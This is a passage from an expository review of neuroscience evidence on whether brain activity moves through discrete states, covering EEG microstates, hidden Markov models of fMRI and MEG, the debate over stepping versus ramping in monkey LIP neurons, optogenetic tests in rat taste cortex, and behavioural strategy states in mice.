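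*EEG microstate sequences from different clustering algorithms are information-theoretically invariant* (von Wegner, Knaut and Laufs, 2018) found that static properties of microstates partly depend on the clustering algorithm, while the information-theoretic properties of the sequence largely do not. The paper concludes that these information-theoretic properties are inherent features of the sequences derived from resting EEG. This is good evidence that they are not a quirk of one algorithm. But every algorithm in such a comparison divides the signal into a few maps, so their agreement cannot show that the divisions exist in the brain.

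The best evidence for stable microstates comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. *MEG cortical microstates* (2022) uses ten states and reports a mean duration of 59.9 ± 1.1 milliseconds. This was significantly longer than in surrogates from a stationary Gaussian process with the same power spectra, relations between channels and distribution of values. Such surrogates provide a much stricter test than shuffled data, and the result suggests that ordinary autocorrelation does not explain the full length of the segments.

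Even so, the size of the difference matters as well as its significance, because an error of about a millisecond would make even a gap of a few milliseconds detectable. Real brain rhythms may also come in stronger bursts than the surrogates contain. During a burst, one spatial pattern could dominate for longer than usual while its strength rises and falls smoothly. The natural next surrogate would be a continuous model that includes such bursts.

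### Order among brain states

Discrete-state models have also revealed regularities that sampling noise would be unlikely to produce. Vidaurre, Smith and Woolrich (2017), in *Brain network dynamics are hierarchically organized in time*, fitted an HMM to resting fMRI and found that some networks were more likely than others to follow a given network. The networks formed two groups, one involving sensory and motor regions and the other involving regions for higher cognition, and activity tended to stay within a group. Each person spent a consistent share of time in each network, and these shares were partly heritable and related to cognitive traits.

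Random errors in short windows would not run in families, so the HMM is measuring something real about people, though not necessarily how they switch between states. If someone's average connectivity resembles one network more than another throughout the scan, the model will assign more time to that network. An analyst could check this by simulating each person's data from a continuous model with that person's average connectivity, then testing whether the times the HMM assigns to each network are just as heritable.

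*Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* (2025) reports a more specific order, a cycle, in MEG recordings. Its HMM has 12 states, each with its own rhythms and pattern of connectivity. Each state describes correlations at lags of up to 28 milliseconds, so the model can represent a fast rhythm within one state instead of switching states during each oscillation. The researchers fitted the model separately to three collections of recordings, which makes it less likely that the cycle is specific to one data set.

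A cycle is better evidence of organised activity than of discrete states. Suppose activity moves around a circle at a slightly irregular speed, and an analyst divides the circle into 12 equal sectors. Activity will nearly always pass from each sector to the same neighbour, so the transition matrix will show a strong cycle even though the borders between sectors are arbitrary. Shuffling the order of the states would destroy the cycle, so a comparison with shuffled data would give a highly significant result. To test for discreteness, the analyst would have to check whether activity spends more time near the middle of each sector than at the borders.

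### Event boundaries in films and stories

People watching a film tend to divide it into events, such as an argument followed by a car journey. Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, asked whether brain activity has similar boundaries. *BrainIAK*, a paper on a software package that includes their method, explains that their HMM assumes a brain region is always in some discrete event state. The model uses the activity of many small volumes of brain tissue to estimate which event the region is in at each time step. The model passes through the events in order, and the analyst chooses the number of events, so the number of segments is not a finding.

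In several regions, including some that integrate information over long periods, the locations of the model's boundaries matched those of the event boundaries that human viewers had marked. The model had no access to the viewers' marks, so they serve as an outside check, like the speaker labels for the recorded meetings.

Some matches would occur by chance. If a 1,500-second film has 25 marked boundaries and a match means falling within 5 seconds of one, the matching zones cover up to 17% of the film. About four of an HMM's 25 boundaries would then match by chance. Because the claim concerns the timing of the boundaries, a suitable surrogate keeps the lengths of the brain's segments and shuffles their order. This preserves persistence exactly and breaks only the link to the film.

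Matches with human marks show that the segments are meaningful, but their persistence could still come from the film. *Large-scale neural dynamics in a shared low-dimensional state space* (2023) examines sitcom episodes that alternate between two storylines, with 13 events per episode. After event boundaries, the probability of a state linked to the default mode network, a group of regions often active at rest, was about 50%, significantly above chance, while the probability of the model's "base" state was about 10%. The result also held in a 50-minute story. The content of any one scene can't easily explain a state that tends to follow boundaries in different storylines, but the state could be a response to the change of scene itself.

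Repeated viewings separate the brain's contribution from the input's more clearly, because the film is identical each time. *Anticipation of temporally structured events in the brain* (2021) compares HMM boundaries across viewings of the same film and finds that, in many regions, activity patterns arrive earlier after the first viewing. The current image and sound cannot explain this shift, so it must depend on something the viewers remember. But the HMM would find the same shift if activity moved gradually from one event's pattern to the next, so the boundaries can reflect memory without being abrupt. To compare the HMM boundaries with human marks, the researchers adjusted the marks for the slow blood response and looked for the time offset that gave the highest correlation. Choosing the best offset raises the correlation even for unrelated series, so any surrogates need the same search.

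## Steps or ramps in single neurons during a decision

Brain imaging pools the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so a smooth signal could come from neurons that each change abruptly. Since 2015, neuroscientists have argued about this possibility in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey's parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. While a monkey decides, the firing rate of many LIP neurons, averaged over trials, climbs or falls gradually. On a single trial, the rate might also change gradually, or it might jump once and stay at its new level. Fitting models of both patterns to the same spikes has not settled the question, because the result depends on seemingly minor details of the models.

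### How steps average into a ramp

In the standard task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to one side while the rest move at random. The motion is stronger when a larger share of the dots drift together. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets, and the experimenter places one target in the recorded neuron's response field, the patch of space that makes it fire. The neuron's average firing rate ramps up before choices of that target and down before choices of the other. Many researchers took this ramp to be a running total of noisy evidence that ends the decision when it reaches a bound.

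Steps in single trials can also produce a ramp in the average. Suppose a neuron's rate jumps from 15 to 30 spikes per second once in each trial, with the jump equally likely at any moment in a 500-millisecond period. At time t, the average rate is 15 + 15F(t), where F(t) is the share of trials in which the jump has happened. That share grows steadily from zero to one over the period, so the average rises in a straight line even though no trial contains a ramp.

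Spike counts vary more across trials when some trials have jumped and others have not, but random spiking makes this extra variance hard to detect. If the spikes follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at a given rate, the variance of a spike count equals its mean. Halfway through the period, a 25-millisecond window contains 0.56 spikes on average, so Poisson noise contributes 0.56 to the variance of the count. The difference between jumped and unjumped trials adds only 0.035.

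A single trial also provides little evidence about whether the firing rate steps or ramps. The neuron fires about 11 spikes in the 500 milliseconds. Even if the rate jumps exactly halfway through and the analyst knows this, the spikes favour the true step over the best straight ramp by only about 0.16 nats on average, or odds of 1.2 to 1. The analyst therefore has to combine many trials, and a small flaw in either model can easily outweigh the evidence about the shape.

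### The 2015 comparison

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the spikes from individual trials. In their stepping model, a neuron starts at an "undecided" rate and can jump once, to a high or a low rate. Motion strength affects when it jumps and in which direction. This is an extreme persistence prior, because the neuron cannot leave its new state before the trial ends. The model divides every trial into at most two segments, whatever the spikes look like.

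The ramping model, called diffusion-to-bound, is a random walk with a constant drift that depends on the motion strength. Once the rate reaches an upper bound, it stays fixed. This model also has a persistence prior, since each value is close to the one before, but the prior doesn't favor flat stretches below the bound.

The team chose 40 neurons whose activity strongly depended on the monkey's choice and whose average rates ramped. They used the spikes from 200 milliseconds after the dots appeared until 200 milliseconds after the dots vanished, and gave neither model the monkey's choices. The team compared the fits using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which averages the misfit over plausible parameter values and adds a penalty for the effective number of parameters. DIC is on twice the scale of the log-likelihood, so a difference of 10, which researchers commonly regard as strong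 support, corresponds to 5 nats.

The stepping model scored better for 31 of the 40 neurons. Support was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six. The median difference in score was 22.1 in favour of stepping, or about 11 nats across all of a neuron's trials.

When Latimer and colleagues lined up the trials by their inferred step times, the average rate was nearly flat on both sides of a sharp jump. This is weak evidence for steps, because an algorithm that looks for the moment of greatest contrast in each trial will also produce a jump when the true rate is a noisy ramp. The team acknowledged that such plots do not rule out the ramping model.

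Two other results seemed stronger. The stepping model explained 40% of the variation in the neurons' variance over time and across motion strengths, while the ramping model predicted this variation less accurately than a constant would have. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the neuron's spike count did, even though the model had been fitted without the choices.

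### When the decision takes place

In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison assumed too much about when the monkey was deciding. The monkey's accuracy did not improve with longer viewing over the range tested, which suggests that it used only part of the evidence. Shadlen and colleagues estimated that it accumulated evidence for between 70 and 310 milliseconds in trials of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds.

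The accumulation could then begin at a different time in each trial. The stepping model allows for this because its step time is random, but the ramping model starts every climb at the same moment. A short ramp that begins at a random time would therefore look more like a step. At 20 spikes per second, a 70-millisecond ramp contains between one and two spikes, too few to reveal its slope.

Shadlen and colleagues also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each providing a certain amount of evidence for one target. If every neuron steps only once, later shapes should change the average rate less than earlier ones, because more neurons have already stepped. The effect of later shapes did not shrink in this way. The group also cited reaction-time experiments, where the monkey answers as soon as it is ready. In these, the rates climbed well before the end of slow decisions.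 If the step marked the finished decision, the rates would have stayed flat until then.

In *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied that these points were about extrapolations their original report had not made. That is a reasonable answer to the experiments with shapes, because neurons might behave differently in a different task, but a poor answer to the objection about timing, which is about whether the two models had an equal chance of fitting the same data.

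### A ramp without a floor

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, objected that the ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one. If the motion pointed away from the neuron's target, the underlying variable could keep drifting downwards, and the model converted negative values to a firing rate close to zero. Real LIP neurons typically settle at around 10 spikes per second on such trials.

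A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for the last 300 milliseconds of a trial, but the model predicts 1 spike per second. The model's log-likelihood for that period will be, on average, 4.2 nats lower than that of a model that predicts the right rate. That difference is about 25 times the evidence that one trial gave about the shape in the earlier example.

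A shallower slope can reduce this penalty, but then the model misses the rapid fall at the start. In the fitted model, some trials can also drift up to the upper bound, so that the average settles at a realistic level even though no single trial does. Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated the model with the parameters from the 2015 fits and found that over 20% of trials with strong motion away from the target reached the upper bound. Mixing very high and very low rates produces a large variance, so the ramping model's poor prediction of the variance could come from the missing floor and is not separate evidence for steps.

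They tested the explanation in the original 40 neurons. Nine had a low state below 2 spikes per second, where a missing floor should matter little, and the ramping model won for five of those. It won for only four of the other 31. If the low rate made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur less than 2% of the time.

Latimer and colleagues had also analysed 16 neurons from a reaction-time experiment, although Shadlen and colleagues thought that only ten of them showed the relevant kind of ramp. The comparison favoured the stepping model for 12 of the 16. Zylberberg and Shadlen randomly removed spikes from these recordings to bring each neuron's low rate close to zero, while preserving the time course of its average rate. Five neurons then switched from stepping to ramping and one switched the other way, so each model was favoured for eight neurons. For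 six of the 16, the difference between the models was now below the usual threshold for strong support. These changes are good evidence of a bias, but because removing spikes also removes information, they don't reliably show how many neurons really step.

In *No cause for pause*, Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017) responded by adding a baseline to the ramping model, after which each model fitted about half the neurons better. They noted that many of the neurons whose better-fitting model changed did not strictly show the classic average ramp, so they were doubtful examples of accumulation. They also found that the stepping model still fitted better when they used only the early part of each trial. This weakens the argument about late spikes but does not rule it out, because Zylberberg and Shadlen estimate that easy decisions take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, so even an early window can contain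 a plateau.

### When ramps begin to resemble steps

Both sides had assumed Poisson spiking, although real neurons can fire more or less regularly than a Poisson process. Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, relaxed that assumption in both models, and stepping was still the better model for more neurons. They then gave the ramping model a baseline and a compressive nonlinearity, which makes the firing rate level off as the underlying variable rises. The revised ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model, and the results generalised to additional data sets.

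| Version of the ramping model | Neurons | Better fit by stepping | Better fit by ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor, Latimer and colleagues | 40, fixed viewing time | 31 | 9 |
| No floor, Latimer and colleagues | 16, reaction time | 12 | 4 |
| No floor, spikes removed by Zylberberg and Shadlen | The same 16 | 8 | 8 |
| With a baseline, Latimer and colleagues | LIP neurons | About half | About half |
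| With a baseline and compression, Zoltowski and colleagues | LIP neurons | Roughly equal | Roughly equal |

An even split between the stepping and ramping models does not mean that LIP contains two kinds of neuron. For many neurons, the improved ramping model needed a high diffusion variance, meaning that noise moved the underlying variable a lot compared with its drift. Zoltowski and colleagues conclude that the two models may be less categorically distinct than their names suggest.

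A random walk without drift illustrates why. If it starts midway between two bounds, the time from its last visit to the starting value until it reaches a bound averages a third of the total. For a decision lasting 300 milliseconds, that is 100 milliseconds, in which a neuron firing at 20 spikes per second produces two spikes. The walk is continuous, but to an analyst with only those two spikes it looks like a long wait followed by a jump. Compression hides still more of the intermediate values, because the firing rate changes little once the variable is high.

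### Why model recovery was not enough

The 2015 comparison had passed a standard check called model recovery. The analyst simulates data from each candidate model, runs the full comparison on the simulated data, and counts how often it selects the model that generated them. A method that fails this check cannot be trusted with real neurons. But passing shows only that the method works on data that one of the candidates could have produced.

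Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the gap using Latimer and colleagues' code. They simulated the original ramping model at five motion strengths, with 20 trials at each, and the comparison correctly chose ramping in all but one data set. They then added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates. The underlying process was still a ramp, but the comparison now strongly favoured stepping. The comparison had worked in the first test because the data simulated from the ramping model lacked the late spikes that the model handles poorly in real recordings.

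Other small mismatches can also reverse the ranking. In simulations of competing decision models, neuroscientists have made the wrong model rank first by slightly changing a distribution, mixing in a second signal, or letting the parameters change over time. Evidence from neurons in macaque cortex suggests that these mismatches are a practical concern. A ranking is therefore more reliable evidence for a particular set of equations than for the general idea behind them, and analysts should check whether it holds under changes that both theories allow.

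*Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* (Genkin, Hughes and Engel, 2021) presents a method that relies less on fixed equations because it learns the shape of the dynamics from the data. The method treats a decision as a particle moving across a landscape, pushed around by noise. On a uniform slope, the particle drifts towards a choice, as in a ramping model. With a barrier on each side of the start, it stays near the start until noise carries it over one of them, as in a stepping model. When the barriers are high, each additional unit of height multiplies the typical wait by about 2.7, so the landscape can also represent everything between a smooth ramp and a rare jump.

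In simulations, when given the noise level and starting values, the method recovered both kinds of landscape from 200 trials, and more accurately from 1,600. But it also had to model correctly how the trials began and ended. Genkin and colleagues simulated a plain slope in a task where each trial ended as soon as the particle reached a boundary. When they left this rule out of the inference, the method inferred a large barrier near one boundary. The simulation had no such barrier, but adding one accounted for the particle never reaching the boundary before the end of a trial. A flexible model can thus produce a false part of a stepping mechanism that compensates for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

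The public reviews of *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions*, a study of mice deciding when to leave a source of reward, call the classifier's low false-positive rate on homogeneous Poisson controls reassuring. These controls fire at a constant rate, so they show only that the classifier seldom finds steps in steady firing. Measuring how often it mistakes a ramp for a step would require a control whose firing rate changes gradually.

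### How much data the comparison needs

*Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* (2026) uses simulations to measure how often a comparison identifies the right model with realistic amounts of data. The simulations vary the firing rate and use 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 trials. With 40 trials, a mean rate of 20 spikes per second and perfect Poisson spiking, the comparison identifies the right model 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 80% takes about 160 trials, or about 320 with a more realistic spread of spike counts.

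Most of the preprint's data come from the Brain-Wide Map, a large collection of recordings from mice. A typical session has about 53 usable trials, so a comparison based on one neuron would often be wrong. Combining neurons recorded at the same time could help, but by the preprint's estimate this needs about 120 neurons. None of the 259 combinations of region and session has that many. The largest has 91, and the median is below 30 in each of the five regions.

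The errors are also lopsided. As the noise in the simulated ramps increases, the comparison still identifies steps but identifies fewer and fewer ramps. If it correctly identified 95% of true steppers but only 40% of true rampers, then in a population of 20 neurons of each kind it would label 19 steppers and 12 rampers as steppers. The total would be 31 of 40, the same as in 2015. These error rates are invented, and the simulations for mice cannot supply the right ones for the monkey data, but converting a count of winning models into a share of neurons requires both rates.

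Processes between stepping and ramping are harder still to classify. The preprint also simulates processes with different degrees of "stepiness", and the comparison chooses the stepping model more than half the time only when stepiness exceeds about 0.78. For a range of intermediate processes, it cannot reliably identify either model. If one model clearly won for such a neuron, the result would partly reflect noise and the choice of models compared.

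A neuron's firing rate may also jump when the animal starts to move. The preprint tests several ways of removing movement-related activity on artificial signals for which the correct answer is known. A simple linear correction works best, while a more flexible one also removes choice signals. Of 301 neurons with a choice signal, the signal remains in 66, 133 or 193, depending on the correction. A step that closely follows a decision could therefore reflect the movement used to report the decision, and no comparison between steps and ramps would detect this.

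### Recording a whole population at once

Researchers recording single neurons had to combine data from many different decisions to get enough spikes. Recording many similar neurons during the same decision avoids this, but LIP neurons with the same response field are not neatly grouped together. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* attributes the difficulty of such recordings to this arrangement, and presents probes long and dense enough to make them possible.

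In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used these probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys, over eight sessions of 1,696 to 2,894 trials each. They combined the neurons' activity into a weighted sum and chose the weights in three ways. The first made the sum rise as steadily as possible before a choice, the second captured the largest shared pattern of variation, and the third averaged the neurons whose response field contained one of the targets. All three gave similar signals, so the result does not depend on choosing weights that favor a ramp.

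On individual trials, the signal wandered up and down instead of rising smoothly. The team measured it at six moments during the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, using 5,927 trials with weak or no net motion. Its variance across trials grew with time and, after an adjustment for variance from other sources, the correlations between moments closely followed the pattern expected from diffusion. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the advance to watching a whole flock of birds turn instead of following one bird.

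Those two statistics alone cannot exclude steps, however. If the entire population jumps together once per trial, up or down with equal probability, and the jump is equally likely at any moment, the variance grows in proportion to time, because the share of trials in which the jump has already happened does. The correlation between the values at 100 and 200 milliseconds is √(100/200), or 0.71, the same as for diffusion. Latimer, Huk and Pillow had similarly found that an earlier test, based on the covariance of spike counts, did not reliably separate ramping from stepping in their data.

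The distribution of values across trials at one moment would distinguish jumps from diffusion. When half the trials have jumped, the other half should still be at the starting level, whereas diffusion spreads the trials smoothly around that level. The wandering traces that Steinemann and colleagues show look much more like diffusion, but some of the wandering is measurement noise. In a 50-millisecond window, the average over 20 neurons that each fire 20 spikes per second has a standard error of about 4.5 spikes per second.

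A more plausible alternative is that individual neurons step at different times within a trial, as Latimer and colleagues suggested in 2015. If 20 neurons each jump by 20 spikes per second, each jump raises their average by only 1 spike per second, and the population appears to change gradually. However, independent jumps would produce nearly the same ramp in every trial, so they could not explain why the signal varies so much between trials with the same stimulus. The jumps would have to depend on a shared variable that itself drifts and diffuses. Single neurons could then step while the population still accumulated evidence.

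*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* also looks for a shared variable, using a flexible model of the kind Genkin and colleagues had developed. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard contained more red or green squares and touched a target when ready. The researchers recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, with 16-channel electrode arrays. The model learns both the landscape of the decision and each neuron's tuning function, which gives its firing rate at every value of the shared variable. Neurons were tuned differently to the same variable, and the landscape suggested attractors, states towards which activity tends to move.

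If one neuron's firing rate rises in proportion to the shared variable, it will ramp as the variable climbs. If another neuron's rate changes only within a narrow range of the variable's values, it will seem to step during the same climb. Because tuning varies in this way, the label "stepping neuron" may describe how a neuron responds to the variable rather than an abrupt event in the decision.

### Accumulation followed by commitment

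A decision may also include both a gradual phase and a sudden change. In experiments, rats heard clicks from both sides and turned towards the side with more. Neuroscientists fitted a flexible network to recordings from many neurons at once. The network could represent a simple accumulator, a pair of competing attractors and other proposed mechanisms, and it recovered the right one from artificial data. In the rats, the clicks drove the neural activity at first. The activity then became largely independent of the clicks and changed direction, which the researchers interpreted as commitment to a choice.

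A simpler model estimates the moment of commitment in each trial, but because it includes a bound, it would find such moments even in a system that never commits. The clicks provide an independent check. Clicks after a real commitment should no longer affect the choice, and the rats' behaviour fits that prediction. But late clicks would lose some influence in an ordinary accumulator too, because a large lead is hard to reverse, so the size of the drop also matters.

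Under this account, a neuron that responds mainly to the first phase will appear to ramp, and one that responds mainly to the second can appear to step. Forcing each neuron into one category would hide the fact that both neurons take part in the same process.

The end of a decision may have its own representation. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained monkeys to look at a neutral target to signal that they had finished deciding, and to reveal their choice only later. They describe distinct but coordinated representations in LIP for these two parts of the task. An abrupt change in one neuron could thus reflect the end of deliberation while other neurons still represent the evidence.

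Researchers broadly agree that LIP neurons can hold a high or low firing rate after a decision, but they still disagree about whether, and how often, a single neuron moves through intermediate rates beforehand. Briefly disturbing the activity could provide better evidence than ranking models again. If activity sits in a stable state behind a barrier, it should return after a small push and move to a new state after a large one. A good accumulator should keep the effect of even a small push. Steinemann and colleagues added a 100-millisecond pulse of weak motion to half of their trials, and its effects on choices and reaction times supported accumulation. But a pulse in the stimulus could also change the probability of a step, and Latimer, Huk and Pillow found that a model without accumulation can reproduce some of the behaviour that others had cited as evidence for accumulation.

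Pushing the neurons directly would avoid that ambiguity. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics for such experiments. In its model, a push temporarily replaces the natural dynamics of the variables it affects. The paper examines how much two models can differ and still predict the same recordings, with and without pushes. In LIP, the difficulty is choosing what to push, because driving one neuron to a higher rate may not change the shared variable. The neuron would then fall back to its old rate whether the population steps or ramps.

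## Hidden Markov states in cortical activity and animal behaviour

The best evidence that a segment from a hidden Markov model (HMM) is real comes from data left out of the model, such as an animal's movements, its response times, or the effect of silencing some neurons for half a second. Experiments with monkeys, rats and mice have found several matches between segments and such data, so the method alone is unlikely to have created the segments. The matches are weaker evidence that the changes between segments were abrupt, because a boundary placed partway through a gradual change can also predict what an animal does next.

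### Sequences of states in monkey cortex

Some of the first HMMs of cortical activity used recordings that Moshe Abeles and colleagues had made from several neurons at once in rhesus monkeys. Gat and Tishby found that the firing patterns distinguished two modes of the monkeys' behaviour. *Cortical activity flips among quasi-stationary states* (1995) reports six to eight states that the model could reliably distinguish. Firing rates stayed roughly constant within a state, and the rates of several neurons changed together at the transitions.

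The joint changes are weak evidence on their own, because the model assigns a single state to all the neurons and so looks for moments when many rates seem to change at once. The paper compares its results with surrogate data and adds two better checks. Different behaviours and stimuli consistently went with different states, and the short-term correlations between pairs of neurons varied from state to state. The model treats neurons as independent within a state, so it could not have used those correlations to place the boundaries. (Measured correlations often rise with firing rates, though, and the model did use the rates.)

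According to Brinkman and colleagues, one of the main results of this early work is that states identified during a stimulus came back later, even without a stimulus. If so, something other than the stimulus must sustain them. But an HMM with six states assigns every later moment to one of the six, so some recurrence is guaranteed. The finding matters only if the old states fit the new activity about as well as states learned from that activity would.

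Seidemann, Meilijson and colleagues (1996) tested how well an HMM could predict a monkey's response during a delay of several seconds, compared with the usual method of averaging the firing rate at each moment over many trials. Both could predict the response, but the averages gained predictive power faster in the first second and the HMM gained it faster over the next three. During those three seconds the averages showed no change in firing, while the HMM found transitions at very different times from trial to trial. Changes at scattered times cancel out in an average, so the HMM detected real changes that averaging had hidden. Brief ramps in firing that began at scattered times would cancel out too.

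*Compositionality in neural control*, a study of monkeys making scribbling movements, considers whether an HMM might return states only because it assumes a Markov process. It proposes checking whether the states line up in time with the parabolic strokes the monkeys draw. A match would rule out the method as the only source of the states. However, neurons in the arm area of motor cortex can also respond to a movement while it happens, so when a state lasts as long as a stroke, the stroke itself might determine the state's length.

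### Silencing taste cortex at the right moment

Researchers can get around that problem by interfering with the neurons. The clearest example comes from the rat's taste cortex, where *Natural stimuli evoke dynamic sequences of states in sensory cortical ensembles* (2007) describes the response to a taste as a sequence of states shared by many neurons. In later accounts the neurons first register that there is liquid on the tongue, then which taste it is, then how palatable it is. The change to palatability comes anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the taste, even when the taste is the same, so the input does not fix its timing. If the taste is bitter, the rat starts to gape 0.2 to 0.3 seconds later. (Gapes are large, rhythmic mouth movements that help to expel the liquid.)

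The transition could still be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Mukherjee, Wachutka and Katz (2019), in *Impact of precisely-timed inhibition of gustatory cortex on taste behavior*, tested this in five rats whose taste cortex they had made sensitive to light. Half a second of light suppressed 60% of the 244 recorded neurons and excited 20%. The light came on 0, 0.7 or 1.4 seconds after the taste, or not at all, in pseudo-random order. Each of the ten main sessions had 128 trials, with two strengths of sugar and two of bitter quinine. The team detected gaping from the electrical activity of a jaw muscle, a signal that the model of the neurons did not use.

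An ordinary HMM would have been unstable with only eight trials for each combination of taste and light, so the team used a change-point model with exactly two changes per trial. The first had to fall between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The second, which marks the start of palatability coding, normally had to fall at least 0.2 seconds after the first but no later than 1.3 seconds. The model returns three segments from every trial, even one that contains only noise, so the segments are not a finding. The experiment tests whether the time of the second change predicts how the light affects the rat.

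| Half a second of light | Start of gaping, compared with about 0.9 s without light |
|---|---|
| From 0 s | About 0.25 s later |
| From 0.7 s, all trials | About 0.25 s later |
| From 0.7 s, transition not yet reached | More than 0.5 s later |
| From 0.7 s, transition reached by 0.65 s | More than 0.3 s earlier |
| From 1.4 s | Very slightly later |

(The two subgroups need not average to the total, because the method estimates one starting time for each group of trials.)

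The team concluded that the same light either delays gaping or has no effect, depending on whether the cortex has already made its transition. The trials with an early transition are less informative than they seem, because gaping in those trials began at around 0.6 seconds on average, and the light, which came on at 0.7 seconds, could not delay gaping that had already started.

The trials without an early transition provide better evidence, but they would have been slow even without the light. If their transitions had otherwise been spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds, with gaping a quarter of a second later, gaping would have started at 1.25 seconds on average, 0.35 seconds later than normal. To account for this selection effect, Mukherjee and colleagues used only the slowest 31% of trials without light for comparison, in which the rats showed no sign of gaping before 1.2 seconds.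 Gaping still started significantly earlier in these trials than in the disrupted trials. Selection therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole delay, although a more direct control would match trials with and without light by the time of their transitions.

The light at 1.4 seconds gives a simpler result that needs no segmentation. Rats kept gaping into this period in 55% of trials with light and 57% without, so taste cortex does not seem necessary for continuing to gape. The team also traced the very slight delay in this condition to 20 of 168 trials in which the light came before the transition. That explanation is hard to assess because, as the paper describes it, the model can place the transition only up to 1.3 seconds, before this light begins. Removing slow trials from one side of a comparison also shrinks a delay whatever caused it.

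A model that placed its changes at random could not have sorted the trials this well, so the experiment is strong evidence that the method didn't create the transition. But it doesn't show that the transition is abrupt. Suppose activity climbs gradually and the rat starts to gape once activity crosses a threshold, but light delivered before the crossing pushes activity back down. The model would put its change point somewhere on the climb, and early change points would still go with early gaping. Mukherjee and colleagues favour an attractor network but allow that a network with thresholds would also fit.

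In *Perturbation of amygdala-cortical projections reduces ensemble coherence of palatability coding in gustatory cortex*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) disrupted the connections from the amygdala to taste cortex continuously for 2.5 seconds. The resulting changes in the cortical response clustered around the times when its known stages begin. Because the disruption was steady, the stages must come from the rat's brain or its response to the taste. However, the clustering is around typical onset times, and a response that speeds up and slows down smoothly could also be more sensitive to disruption at some times than at others.

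Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023), in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making in the mouse gustatory cortex*, studied mice that had to use taste to make a choice. They found states that carried information about the taste, then an abstract cue, then the decision, and related these states to how well the mice performed. This extends the earlier results to a learned task, but a correlation with performance is weaker evidence than the results of disrupting the neurons would be.

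### On and off episodes in visual cortex

Neurons in a small patch of visual cortex tend to alternate together between On episodes of vigorous firing and Off episodes of faint firing. In 2016, researchers recording from area V4 in monkeys reported that these episodes depended on attention, and that a monkey's performance depended on whether the local neurons were On or Off at the time. They used a two-state HMM to label the episodes from spikes alone, so the direction of attention and the monkey's performance are independent checks on the labels.

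*Cortical state dynamics and selective attention define the spatial pattern of correlated variability* finds that a two-state HMM gives the most parsimonious fit to such activity. Episode durations are irregular and roughly exponential, which matches the HMM's assumption of a constant chance of switching. On episodes last longer when the monkey attends to the part of the visual field that the neurons respond to. In the paper's network model, attention adds a little excitation, which makes a switch from On to Off less likely.

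A smooth signal would also produce longer On episodes if attention raised its average. In the autoregressive series from the earlier comparison with surrogate data, each value is 0.95 times the last plus noise. If we label the series On whenever it is above zero, the On runs last 9.9 steps on average. Raising the whole series by a quarter of a standard deviation increases that average to 12.2 steps, even though the series has no states.

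The length of Off episodes could help separate the two explanations. It falls from 9.9 to 8.2 steps in the smooth series, but stays the same in a two-state system where attention changes only the chance of switching from On to Off.

*Top-down coordination of local cortical state during selective attention* fits one HMM jointly to V4 and the primary visual cortex, V1. Its four states are the four combinations of On and Off in the two areas. When both areas were in the same phase, V4 was more likely to switch first, whether from On to Off or from Off to On (p < 0.001). This held wherever the monkey was attending, and also while it only fixed its gaze. V4 would also tend to switch first if the two areas switched independently and V4 did so more often, so this result doesn't establish that V4 leads V1. To separate the two explanations, one could test whether a switch in V4 makes an early switch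 in V1 more likely than V1's usual rate predicts.

### Engaged and biased mice

HMMs can also find states in behaviour without brain recordings. Mice often make mistakes when the right answer is obvious, and researchers traditionally treat these lapses as independent, as if the animal flipped a biased coin before each trial. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, asked whether lapses come in long spells instead.

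They used data from 37 trained mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. In their model, each hidden state is a rule for choosing:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x))

The inputs x are the contrast and side of the pattern, a constant for bias, the previous choice, and a term for repeating a choice after a reward and switching after an error. Each state has its own weights w, which set the influence of each input. If the state is redrawn at random on every trial and one state ignores the pattern, the model becomes the traditional lapse model.

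With three states, most mice had an "engaged" rule that relied on the pattern and two rules with strong biases, one to each side. One example mouse was 90% accurate when engaged and about 60% accurate in either biased state. Across the mice, the median time in a state was 24 trials when engaged and 12 or 13 when biased. In a traditional model with a lapse rate of 20%, lapses last only 1.25 trials on average. The mice switched state in 83% of 2,017 sessions, so the states do not just reflect differences in performance from day to day.

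Ashwood and colleagues tested the model on whole sessions left out of the fit, and the three-state model predicted choices better than the lapse model for all 37 mice. For the example mouse, the gain was 0.09 bits per trial, which makes each choice about 6% more probable on average. Over the mouse's 900 test trials, the full set of choices is about 10²⁴ times more probable under the three-state model than under the lapse model.

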